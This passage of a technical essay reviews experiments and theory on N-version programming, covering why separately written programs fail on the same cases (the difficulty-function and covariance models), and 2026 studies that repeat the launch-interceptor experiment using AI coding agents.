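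Both versions left one output unset after a system failure, but Walker and Caglayan found that this shared mistake never made both versions fail on the same case. Nearly all the overlap in failures must therefore have come from a different fault, a wrongly initialised variable in the UCLA version that had no counterpart in the Illinois version.

Across all 20 versions, Walker and Caglayan attributed the correlation in 14 pairs to similar misconceptions and listed 17 more pairs in which unrelated errors caused failures on the same cases. A typical misconception concerned the six comparisons the program makes between neighbouring faces to find a bad sensor. Five versions, from three universities, mishandled the situation where four of the six were out of tolerance, generally because their programmers had assumed it would never arise.

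Having different universities write the versions did not significantly reduce such shared misconceptions. Walker and Caglayan calculated the reliability of systems that combined versions from different sites in two ways, and found a modest improvement with one method and none with the other. They noted that location was a weak form of diversity because the sites shared a specification and some methods, and they recommended requiring teams to develop and test their programs differently.

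### Larger and later groups of programs

The result most favourable to N-version programming came from Hong Kong. In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates each wrote a navigation program in C from the same corrected version of NASA's specification. After an acceptance test of about 1,200 cases, Cai and colleagues ran the versions on 100,000 cases. Thirty versions never failed. The other four failed a total of 4,731 times. Two versions failed together on 57 cases, and three or more never failed on the same case.

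If these four versions had failed independently, their separate failure rates would give about 63 coincident failures in total, which is close to the observed number. But the individual pairs were correlated, and the positive and negative correlations happened to cancel out in the total. Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with about 17 expected by chance.

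Cai and colleagues credit the improvement to a stable specification, better-trained students and a cleaner development protocol, much as Avizienis had argued. They estimate that a vote among three versions would fail about 15,000 times less often than a single version. That figure is too high because they count each coincident failure as defeating only one of the 5,984 possible trios, when it defeats all 32 trios that contain both faulty versions. With this correction the gain is about 450 times, still far larger than in the earlier experiments.

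Programming contests supply much larger populations of programs. The Online Judge website accepts programs for set problems from anyone and checks them automatically against a benchmark. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used more than 2.5 million of these programs, written for over 1,500 problems, to test common assumptions about diversity. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written for a single problem. These form about 650 million pairs, compared with 351 for Knight and Leveson's 27 versions.

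Van der Meulen and Revilla (2005) had already taken a position between the two camps. They accepted that separate teams can make similar mistakes and that this limits what a pair of programs gains, but they thought diversity still appeared to offer more than trying to write one highly reliable program. Contest programs are good evidence of how often strangers make the same mistakes, but the problems are short, and nobody kept the contestants apart as Knight and Leveson had kept their students.

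### What a vote of three gained

Rejecting the hypothesis that versions fail independently does not settle how much voting helps. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates for single versions and for three-version votes in three experiments. The last column of the table below shows the voting failure rate expected if failures were independent, calculated from the single-version rate p as 3p²(1 − p) + p³. All figures are failures per million cases.

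| Experiment | One version | Vote among three, observed | Vote among three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |
| Kelly | 270,000 | 200,000 | 179,000 |

In the Knight and Leveson experiment, voting greatly reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues calculate from the unrounded data that a vote failed 19 times less often than a single version. With independent failures, it would have failed hundreds of times less often. That estimate treats the 27 versions as equally reliable. Allowing for their differences, a vote would have failed about once in a million cases if failures were independent, compared with the observed rate of 37 per million.

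The near-independent average in the NASA row is misleading because two versions produced nearly all the failures, so a trio's result depends on whether it contains both of them. Only 18 of the 1,140 possible trios do, and those 18 are wrong on more than 2% of cases, about four times the failure rate of the average single version. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of trios, depending on the operating mode, corrected every failure, while one in ten cut failures by 20% or less. An organisation that commissions three versions cannot know in advance which kind of trio it will get.

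Estimates of the average NASA gain vary widely for the same reason. The table implies a 30-fold improvement, Bishop gives a factor of four, and Walker and Caglayan's pooled counts imply a factor of about 13. Littlewood and colleagues calculate the gain separately for six system states, defined by how many sensors had failed, and get factors from 2 to 64.

Kelly's experiment has the weakest data, with 18 versions run on only 100 cases, which he may have chosen for their difficulty. Its results are still the most relevant to human judgement. Analysts facing hard questions are likely to be wrong far more often than once in a thousand, and their error rates are probably nearer Kelly's 27% than the rates in the other two rows. At 27%, three independent channels would still get about 18% of cases wrong after a vote, compared with 20% for Kelly's versions. Correlation therefore did little harm,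 because even independent voting would have removed only a third of the errors, and voting among Kelly's versions removed about a quarter.

When channels are wrong this often, reducing each one's error rate usually helps more than making them more independent. Cutting Kelly's single-version error rate from 27% to 15% would help more than adding two perfectly independent versions.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

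Three versions cost more than one, and the extra money could instead go toward improving a single program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diverse channels running in parallel beat even a single program built with the best available development methods, especially where failure is expensive. He accepted that the versions would not fail independently, but judged that a vote among three ordinary versions would still improve reliability over one ordinary version by more than those methods would. He expected this advantage to grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

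Littlewood and colleagues accept that diverse systems are on average more reliable than single versions, but they dispute Hatton's claim that the advantage grows as the versions become more reliable. The Knight and Leveson data partly support Hatton. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions, the gain from voting first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold, then rose to 59-fold once they had removed ten. When they removed the best versions instead, the gain mostly shrank, from 15-fold to about 8-fold. The NASA data show roughly the opposite pattern. Voting reduced failures only about twofold in the state where single versions were most reliable, and 64-fold in one of the two states where they were least reliable.

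Neither experiment was designed to test this, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge. Their modelling suggests that dependence between versions can rise or fall as the versions improve, and that it is very difficult to predict which will happen. They conclude that developers cannot rely on diversity always being the cheaper option, and would have to measure the dependence to find out.

In a 2001 *IEEE Software* article, summarised in the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion to Hatton. He argued that a team with limited time and money should almost always spend it all on one reliable implementation rather than divide it among three that vote. He and Hatton differ mainly over how much extra effort can improve the reliability of a single program, and counts of coincident failures cannot settle that question.

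Years before Hatton and Sha wrote, Knight and Leveson warned in their reply against relying on N-version programming for the most demanding systems. American aviation regulators require that critical failures in airliners be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than one per billion flight hours. Knight and Leveson said that nobody had shown that N-version programming could guarantee that level, that they knew only of counterexamples, and that the technique would not have been their first choice for improving safety.

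They knew of only one experiment that had compared N-version programming with the alternatives. In 1988 Timothy Shimeall and Leveson used eight versions of a program to compare voting with methods that find and remove faults before use. They found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Voting also handles those faults worst, so additional ordinary testing would not make up for this weakness.

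Separately written versions can also help find faults during development. Engineers run them on the same inputs and investigate the differences, a method called back-to-back testing. Bishop reports that it found 18 of 27 faults in launch interceptor programs and 123 of 270 in another experiment by Leveson and Shimeall, as many as any other method they tried. In a repeat of the reactor protection experiment, it found 31 of 33. Bishop thinks different procedures may explain part of the gap. The reactor researchers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, and tested again after each repair. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only when a majority correctly outvoted the faulty program, so they did not record faults when two versions were wrong and one was right.

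## Why separately working people fail on the same cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why separately written programs can fail together. If some cases are harder than others, people working apart will tend to go wrong on the same ones, so even perfect isolation between teams does not make their failures independent.

### The difficulty function

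Eckhardt and Lee start from the population of all programmers who might write a program to a given specification. The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of this population whose programs would fail on case x. If θ(x) is 0.02, a randomly chosen version has a 2% chance of failing on x. Commissioning a version is modeled as drawing a program at random from the population, and commissioning two from separate teams as two independent draws, though real projects rarely keep teams separate enough for the draws to be fully independent.

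On any single case, the two versions then fail independently, and the probability that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). But nobody knows which case will come up next, so the rate at which both fail in use is the average of θ² over all cases, weighted by how often each one arises. Write E[ ] for such an average. A single version's failure rate is E[θ], and for two versions:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

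The term (E[θ])² is the single-version failure rate squared, which is how often both versions would fail if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Unless every case is equally hard, this variance is positive, and pairs drawn from the same population fail together more often, on average, than independence predicts.

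Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins. Suppose each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and somebody picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The coins don't affect each other, so the excess comes from the condition they share.

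How much more often programs fail together than independence predicts depends on how much difficulty varies between cases, not on the average difficulty. If 60% of programmers failed on each case, their failures would be independent, although their programs would be useless. Programs would be far more reliable if almost every case were easy and a few were very hard, but their rare failures would tend to fall on the same hard cases.

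### A hundred questions

Take 100 questions, each equally likely to come up. On 90 of them a channel has a 2% chance of being wrong, and on the other ten it has a 60% chance. Its overall error rate is:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078

Now add a second channel of the same kind, which works separately but finds the same ten questions hard. The chance that both are wrong is:

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.00036 + 0.036 = 0.036

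The two channels are both wrong on the same 3.6% of questions. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 0.078², or 0.6%. The ten hard questions account for 99% of these shared errors.

A randomly chosen question has a 10% chance of being one of the hard ones. If the first channel gets it wrong, that chance rises to 77%, because most errors occur on hard questions. The second channel's chance of getting the same question wrong therefore rises from 7.8% to 47%. Littlewood and colleagues explain that seeing one version fail suggests that the case is probably a difficult one.

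Agreement is least reliable on hard questions, where a decision-maker most needs it. If each question has only two possible answers, two channels of this kind agree on 52% of the hard questions, and 69% of those shared answers are wrong.

The model differs more from independence when failures are rarer and more concentrated. Littlewood and colleagues work through a small case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. The average program fails on 0.58% of the inputs it meets, and a pair fails together on 0.37%. If failures were independent, the pair would fail together on 0.003%, so the rate in the model is about 110 times as high, compared with six times as high in the example of 100 questions.

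### When a vote makes things worse

Hard cases also weaken majority voting. When three channels of the same kind answer the 100 questions, the majority is wrong on 6.6%, barely better than one channel, which is wrong on 7.8%. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on 1.7%.

On a hard question each channel has a 60% chance of being wrong, and the majority of three has a 65% chance. Adding more channels raises that chance further. The overall error rate is 6.8% with five channels, and with fifteen or more the vote is worse than a single channel. With a very large number of channels the rate approaches 10%, because the majority gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong.

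Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting improves reliability on average if no case causes more than half of the population of versions to fail. An average failure rate below 50% is not enough. In one of their illustrations, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added, though it stayed above that of a single version.

Even mild variation in difficulty across cases can greatly increase the number of versions needed to reach a given failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee considered a pattern they thought reasonable for real software, in which no program fails on 99% of the cases and at most a tenth of programs fail on any of the others. If versions failed independently, five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes seventeen.

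### Why the same case is hard for different people

The difficulty function counts how many programs fail on a case but doesn't show why. Brilliant and colleagues found that the launch programs failed on the same cases sometimes because they contained logically equivalent errors, and sometimes because the same unusual inputs exposed unrelated errors. They took the equivalent errors as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others, and built a formal model to explain the unrelated ones.

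Three radar points that lie almost on a line show how unrelated errors could coincide. A programmer who checks the angle they form must work near 180 degrees, where cosines lose precision. Another programmer may handle the angle correctly but, to decide whether the points fit inside a given circle, compute the circle that passes through all three. That circle is enormous, and the calculation can go wrong for different reasons. The two faults are in different parts of the code and reflect different misunderstandings, but the same input exposes both. In the model, θ is high for that input whichever mistake a programmer makes.

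Unrelated errors can cause failures on the same case, as Walker and Caglayan also found in the NASA programs, so correcting one common misconception may not make a case easy. This also explains why Brilliant and colleagues expected little from small changes in how programmers work. Such changes may affect which mistakes people make but not which inputs they tend to get wrong.

Some difficulty comes from the people rather than the problem. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that organisations that never communicate may hire staff from similar schools who use the same reference books, and so share blind spots. The model already covers this, because a shared blind spot is a set of cases that are difficult for that population. Isolating the teams does not reduce that difficulty.

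Difficulty therefore depends on both the case and the way people work on it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if managers change how teams develop programs, they also change the difficulty function. It may then be possible to choose two ways of working whose hard cases differ.

### Using different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. A method here means everything that managers impose on a team, such as its programming language, its tools and its testing procedure. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA for method A and θB for method B. For a given case x, the chance that a version from each method fails is θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over all cases gives:

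P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if those cases tend to be easy for the other, and the two channels then fail together less often than independence predicts. When the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which cannot be negative.

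In the example of 100 questions, suppose the second channel is also wrong on 60% of ten hard questions and 2% of the rest, but its hard questions are ten different ones. Twenty questions are now hard for one channel and easy for the other, and 80 are easy for both:

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0024 + 0.00032 = 0.0027

If the two channels share no hard questions, both are wrong on 0.27% of questions, less than half the 0.6% expected if they failed independently. If they share five hard questions, both are wrong on about 2%. Halving the number of shared hard questions therefore removes only about half of the coincident errors, and the remaining rate is about three times what independence would give.

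It is unclear how often real methods produce negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment in which Knight and Ammann had deliberately planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case contrived, and detecting the negative correlation took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other, far more than any ordinary project would have.

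Different methods can still be worth using when the covariance is positive. Littlewood and Miller proved that if two versions by method A are as reliable a pair, on average, as two by method B, then one of each is at least as good. The reason is short. The square (θA − θB)² cannot be negative on any case, so its average cannot be negative either. Expanding it gives:

E[θAθB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

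The left side is the chance that a mixed pair fails together. The right side is the average of the chances for two A versions and for two B versions. If those two chances are equal, a mixed pair is no more likely to fail together than a pair built with one method, and it is less likely to whenever the difficulty functions differ. A manager with no reason to prefer one method should therefore use both.

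The guarantee no longer holds if one method is less accurate than the other, and then accuracy has to be weighed against difference. Suppose the second channel is wrong on 30% of questions, spread evenly over the easy and the hard. It makes nearly four times as many errors as the first, but both are wrong on only 2.3% of questions, compared with 3.6% for two channels with the first's accuracy and blind spots. On the questions the first channel gets wrong, the weaker channel is right 70% of the time, while a second channel like the first is right only 53% of the time. The advantage would disappear if the weaker channel were wrong on 47% of questions or more.

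The weaker channel also raises many more false alarms. Exactly one channel is right on 33% of questions, up from 8%, and in five out of six of these cases it is the first channel. A decision-maker who cannot tell which channel to believe would do better to ignore the second, even though it catches more errors.

Littlewood and colleagues note that in a majority vote, three versions produced by three equally reliable methods can do worse than three produced by a single method. Suppose each method is certain to fail on ten of 100 questions. If all three versions use the same method, the vote is wrong on those ten. If they use different methods, and both methods in each pair fail on five questions that the third answers correctly, there are fifteen questions on which two of the three versions fail. The vote is then wrong on 15% of questions instead of 10%. Using different methods can therefore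 increase the chance that most versions fail, even when it reduces the chance that all of them do.

### Measuring the overlap between two channels

The formulas so far average over populations of possible versions. The equivalent calculation for two particular channels uses their actual results, with each channel scoring 1 on every case it gets wrong and 0 on every case it gets right. Littlewood and colleagues show that the chance of both being wrong on the same case equals the product of their error rates plus the covariance of these scores.

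The size of a covariance is hard to interpret, because it depends on how often the channels fail. Dividing it by the two scores' standard deviations gives phi, the error correlation. If pA and pB are the two error rates:

phi = (P(both wrong) − pA·pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

Rearranging this gives the rate of joint error from three numbers that a test can measure:

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + phi·√(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB))

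For two channels that share all ten hard questions, phi is 0.42, and the formula gives 0.078² + 0.42 × 0.078 × 0.922, or 3.6%, as before. The table shows the same calculation for each version of the example. In every row, each channel alone is wrong on 7.8% of questions.

| Second channel's hard questions | Both wrong | phi | Share of the first channel's errors on which the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
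| The same ten | 3.6% | 0.42 | 53% |
| Five the same, five different | 2.0% | 0.19 | 75% |
| (Independent errors) | 0.6% | 0 | 92% |
| Ten different | 0.27% | −0.05 | 97% |

Phi needs care because its limits depend on the error rates. Two channels that are each wrong 7.8% of the time cannot have a phi below about −0.08, the value when they are never wrong together. If one channel fails more often than the other, phi cannot reach 1. The 0.59 for versions 8 and 20 of the launch program is the highest value their failure rates allow, because version 20 failed on every case version 8 got wrong.

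A small phi can also be serious when failures are rare. The average Virginia–Irvine pair failed together about 30 times as often as independence predicts, yet its phi is only about 0.02, calculated from the failure rates in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014). In the example of 100 questions, a phi of 0.42 raises joint errors only sixfold.

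Phi also depends on which cases the test includes. Two channels of the same kind have a phi of 0 on the ten hard questions alone and on the 90 easy ones alone, because the questions within each group are equally hard. Phi reaches 0.42 only when a test mixes the two groups. A researcher who tested the channels only on the hard questions would find independent errors, even though both channels would be wrong on 36% of the questions. A measured phi should therefore not be applied to a different set of cases without a reason to think the mix of difficulty is similar.

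### What separate teams may still have in common

Both models assume that each team's work is a separate random draw. Complete isolation is unlikely in practice, so Salako and Strigini asked what happens when the draws are not separate. They use the term "common influence" for anything uncertain that affects more than one team, such as a correction to the specification, a shared set of test cases or a change of deadline.

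A common influence differs from a shared blind spot because its effect varies from one project to the next. The blind spot is there every time people with that training do the work. A misleading correction to the specification is there only if the manager happened to issue it, and then every team receives it. Even on a single case, two teams exposed to the same correction no longer fail independently. Salako and Strigini show that the chance of a joint failure gains another term:

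P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB) + C

Here C is the additional covariance that the common influences produce, averaged over all cases. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero if the teams share no such influences.

The example shows how much C can matter. Suppose both channels consult the same reference source, which has a 1% chance of being wrong on any question that both find easy, and always repeat its mistakes. Suppose they also make fewer other mistakes on these questions, so each is still wrong on 2% of them. Testing either channel alone would show no change. But joint errors rise from 3.6% to 4.5% for two channels with the same hard questions, and from 0.27% to about 1% for two with different hard questions. The second pair now makes more joint errors than independent channels would, so the shared source has cancelled the benefit of using methods with different weaknesses.

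Salako and Strigini then looked for project changes that would reduce joint failures without measuring difficulty. If two teams work in statistically identical ways, replacing a common influence with two separate ones of the same kind never makes the pair less reliable on average. For example, testing each version on its own randomly generated cases is at least as good as testing both on one shared set of the same size. This assumes the change leaves each team's work as good as before. Cancelling the shared tests would also remove a common influence, but would probably leave both versions worse.

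For teams that work differently, the same replacement helps if the influence pushes both in the same direction. For example, a client who brings the deadline forward probably makes every case harder for both teams. An influence that hinders one team on the cases where it helps the other makes them less likely to fail together, so managers should keep it. One way to create such an influence is to let the teams choose their own algorithms but require the second to avoid the first team's choices. Salako and Strigini also proved that Littlewood and Miller's result about mixing two equally good methods still holds when the teams share influences.

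Salako and Strigini's analysis weakens the case for always isolating teams completely. Boeing argued against diversity for the 777 on the grounds that isolation restricts useful conversation. Salako and Strigini object that this treats total isolation and a single version as the only options, when a project can choose something in between. Correcting an error in the specification removes a cause of failure from every version, but it may also spread one team's view of the problem to the others. Which effect is larger depends on probabilities that are usually unknown, and they found no general rule for when direct communication between teams helps.

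### What the models cannot tell an assessor

These models are much less useful to an engineer or regulator who must judge a finished system than to a manager planning one, because the difficulty function is almost never known. Littlewood and colleagues point out that estimating θ for one case would require running many separate versions on it, which a project that commissions two or three versions cannot do.

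The results are also averages, so a particular pair of versions may do much better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two versions may happen to fail on entirely separate cases even if they come from a population whose failures are independent on average. One such pair is weak evidence that separate work produces complementary errors, just as two heads in two tosses are weak evidence that a coin is biased.

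Experiments don't give engineers a figure they can use across projects either. Popov and colleagues calculate that the average Virginia–Irvine pair failed 30 times as often as independence predicts, but 1/64 as often as the average single version. Suppose better methods made every version 100 times more reliable. The pair would then fail about once in a billion cases if the first ratio stayed the same, but about once in ten million if the second did. The two ratios cannot both be constant, and Popov and colleagues know of no theory for choosing between them. Assuming a constant phi gives about the same answer as the second ratio and is no better justified.

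The average failure rate may also be the wrong measure for somebody who will build only one system and wants to avoid an unusually bad one. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical project in which a second version only halves the average failure rate but lowers the rate that an assessor could claim with 99% confidence by a factor of ten. This could happen if the good versions all share the same few faults, while the bad versions have additional faults that differ. The second channel then mainly protects against the first turning out badly. Popov and colleagues find that forcing teams to use different methods limits the worst-case harm when managers do not know which method will prove reliable.

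Two programs that work from different information can't be assumed to fail independently. In a reactor, one protection program might decide whether to shut down from temperature and another from pressure, an arrangement engineers call functional diversity. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Design Diversity* that an assessor who finds no common component in two such programs still may not multiply their failure rates, because situations that are hard to handle from temperature readings may also be hard to handle from pressure readings. The programs may also rely on equivalent mathematical routines, or their computers may become overloaded in the same emergency. Functional diversity is still a good way to pursue reliability, but its benefit has to be measured.

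An assessor can avoid the problem if one channel is simple enough that it might contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 cases, and a very simple backup has a one in 10,000 chance of containing any fault. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that multiplying these two figures, to get one in ten million, may be reasonable. The chance that the backup contains a fault is the same for every case, so a hard case cannot raise both figures at once. The argument suits a short program that engineers can prove correct, but it has no obvious use where the backup is a group of people who will certainly make some mistakes.

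Testing channels separately on different classes of case can also narrow the range of possible joint error rates. In the earlier example of two channels with ten different hard questions each, suppose an assessor knows each channel's error rate on three classes of question: those hard for the first channel, those hard for the second, and the remaining 80. Within each class, the channels cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, which is 2% of the time in every class. The assessor can therefore be sure that the joint error rate is at most 2%, without assuming anything about independence. Without the classes, the assessor could only be sure that it is at most 7.8%.

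The assessor can also estimate a lower limit by assuming that errors are independent within each class, which gives 0.27%. Littlewood and colleagues regard this as optimistic, since questions in the same class usually still vary in difficulty. When they applied the upper limit to the NASA experiment, it was sometimes lower than the product of the two versions' overall failure rates. In those cases, the assessor could claim a lower rate of joint failure by knowing where each version was weak than by assuming that the versions failed independently.

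## The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Estimating how hard a case is takes many versions of the same program, and few projects could afford to have people write them. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs from a written request, have made this much cheaper. In June 2026 Ron and colleagues used coding agents to repeat the 1986 experiment, and in July another group ran a broader test on contest problems.

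### The launch problem again

A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run code and try again. Ron and colleagues used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) to run a total of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts.

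Every agent received the exact specification Knight and Leveson had given their students, along with the fifteen worked examples and the function for comparing numbers to six digits. The prompt suggested no algorithm. As in 1986, a program then had to pass 200 random cases, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five produced programs that crashed immediately and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer. The Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to repair a program that failed this test.

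Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions on the same million cases and compared all 241 outputs with those of a reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests of their own. The reference program is unlikely to be wrong, because 27 versions matched it on every output of every case.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
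| Average failures per version, in a million cases | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |

In each experiment, 21 versions failed at least once. The agents' programs were better individually, but a vote among three of them failed more often than a vote among three of the students'. The comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues drew their test cases uniformly from the possible inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson aimed for a realistic mix.

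The test of independence is the same as in 1986. There were 429 coincident failures, against 115 expected under independence (z = 29.2), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the excess.

Coincident failures were 3.7 times as frequent as expected under independence, compared with ten times in 1986, but the ratio is lower only because of one Python version. That version failed on 10,469 cases, more than all the others combined, so it would overlap with them fairly often by chance, which raises the expected number. Without it, the expected number is about 31. The observed number is still 429, because at least two other versions failed on each of those cases, so the ratio rises to about 14.

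### Eighteen versions, 419 cases

Nearly all the overlap comes from one set of 419 cases. Ron and colleagues' published pair counts imply that sixteen versions failed on exactly these cases, and that two more, including the bad Python version, failed on these and some others. The other ten coincident failures are cases where one Pascal and one Python version both failed.

The eighteen versions came from different harnesses and covered all three languages, with eight in Rust, five in Pascal and five in Python. Phi, the error correlation, can be calculated only for pairs in which both versions failed at least once. Of the 210 such pairs, 121 have a phi of exactly 1.

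| Pairs in which both versions failed | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness | 52 | 65% |
| Different harnesses | 158 | 55% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% |

Changing the harness or the language lowered the share of identical pairs by ten percentage points or less. In most pairs, at least one version had no failures, so the two had none in common. Two of the 48 versions picked at random would have about a 14% chance of sharing at least one failure.

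Ron and colleagues also tested each language separately and found the same 419 coincident failures in each. The z value was 81 for Python, 187 for Rust and 253 for Pascal. Independence predicted fewer coincident failures in Pascal, which had the fewest versions, and more in Python, which had the version with 10,469 failures. The z values differ because of these predictions, so the higher value for Pascal doesn't mean that its versions overlapped most.

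The difficulty function can be estimated from the 48 versions. It is about 0.38 on the 419 cases, where 18 of the 48 versions failed, and close to zero on nearly all the others. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this pattern produces the largest departure from independence.

### The wrong circle

The 419 failures come from two of the fifteen launch conditions. Condition 9 holds if at least one set of three radar points, a given number of places apart in the list, cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 has the same requirement, and some set of three must also fit inside a circle of another radius. To decide either one, a program has to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three.

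When the three points form a triangle with no angle wider than 90 degrees, the smallest circle enclosing them is the circle through all three. When one angle is wider, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. The circle through all three points is then larger, and it grows without limit as the triangle flattens.

The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the condition specifies a radius of 8, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

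The fault rarely affects the output, because the condition depends only on whether any set of three points is too spread out. If one set is, a faulty program still gives the right answer despite its error. An error in one condition can also disappear when the program combines that condition with others, as Bishop pointed out about this specification. Versions with the fault therefore failed on only 0.04% of cases, and each had a 92% chance of passing the 200-case test.

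Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification, where it is hard or ambiguous. For the circle fault, the specification was hard rather than ambiguous. Conditions 9 and 14 depend on whether three points can or cannot be "contained in or on a circle", which has only one meaning. The agents got the geometry wrong, much as some of the students had when they forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees.

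The specification has a defect in conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles. Its glossary allows programmers to measure an angle clockwise or anticlockwise on the grounds that the conditions come out the same either way, but this is true only in exact arithmetic. An angle of 0.5 radians measured one way is 5.78 radians measured the other way, and a comparison to six significant digits is ten times coarser for the larger number. Two programs that both follow the instructions can therefore disagree in borderline cases. Versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle the opposite way from the reference program and failed on some of these cases. The defect was also in the 1986 text. It accounts for at most a small part of the overlap among the agents' versions.

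### What voting gained

To measure the benefit of voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average version failed on 387 cases in a million, the average group on 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that gain comes from the Python version with 10,469 failures. It was the only version to fail on 10,050 of those cases, so any vote corrects them. A version this bad had only about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test, and a slightly longer test would probably have rejected it. Without it, the average version fails on about 173 cases and the average group on about 123, so voting removes 29% of failures instead of 66%.

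Of the remaining groups, those with at most one of the eighteen versions with the shared failures almost always make no mistakes, because the other versions outvote it. The 5,406 groups with two or three of these versions fail on all 419 cases, as often as a single version with the circle fault would. Another 46 groups fail because they contain the Pascal and Python versions that share ten failures. Together, these make up the 31.5% of groups that fail at least once. If the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases.

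Adding versions to the vote helps slowly. About 27% of groups of five drawn from the 48 versions would have a majority with the shared failures, compared with about 23% of groups of seven. A vote among all 48 would be right on every case, because only 18 versions have the shared failures.

Requiring a different language for each version does not help. Of the 3,978 groups with one version in each language, 32% contain at least two of the eighteen, compared with 31% of all groups. The figure is 17% for groups written entirely in Python and 45% for those entirely in Rust. These differences come from a few dozen versions and could be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that mixing languages protects against this kind of fault.

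None of the eleven Codex versions that passed the acceptance test failed on any case. Someone who knew this in advance could use one of them without a vote, but finding out requires testing. An acceptance test of about 7,100 random cases would have had a 95% chance of catching a version with the circle fault. Such a test needs correct answers to compare with. Without them, comparing the versions' outputs would still have exposed the problem, because eighteen versions disagreed with the other thirty on each of the 419 cases. Ron and colleagues similarly suggest using shared faults to find where a specification needs work.

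The experiment covers one small problem. Each combination of model and language produced only one program, so a repeat would give different counts. The specification has been public since 1986, and the models may have seen it or solutions to it during training. Ron and colleagues list shared training data among the factors that could lead the agents to make similar mistakes.

### Contest problems

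In the much broader July study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems. The models wrote in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust and answered three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

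Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed those with short solutions and those that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed. Each remaining problem had about 30 tests, two-thirds of which covered edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. As an acceptance test, they ran three basic tests on each program and discarded the 41% that failed any of them.

For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if their failures were independent. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases, 72% did.

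They then measured the benefit of voting by what they call redundancy effectiveness, the gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Here a program counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test.

Suppose three programs attempt a problem with 30 tests. One passes everything and the other two each fail three tests, so a program picked at random has a one in three chance of being fully correct. If the failures fell at random, the two faulty programs would both fail a given test 1% of the time, and the vote would pass all 30 tests with probability 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The possible gain is 0.74 − 0.33, or 0.41. If the vote is fully correct in only half of many such groups, the actual gain is 0.50 − 0.33, or 0.17, and the effectiveness is 0.17 / 0.41, or 0.41.

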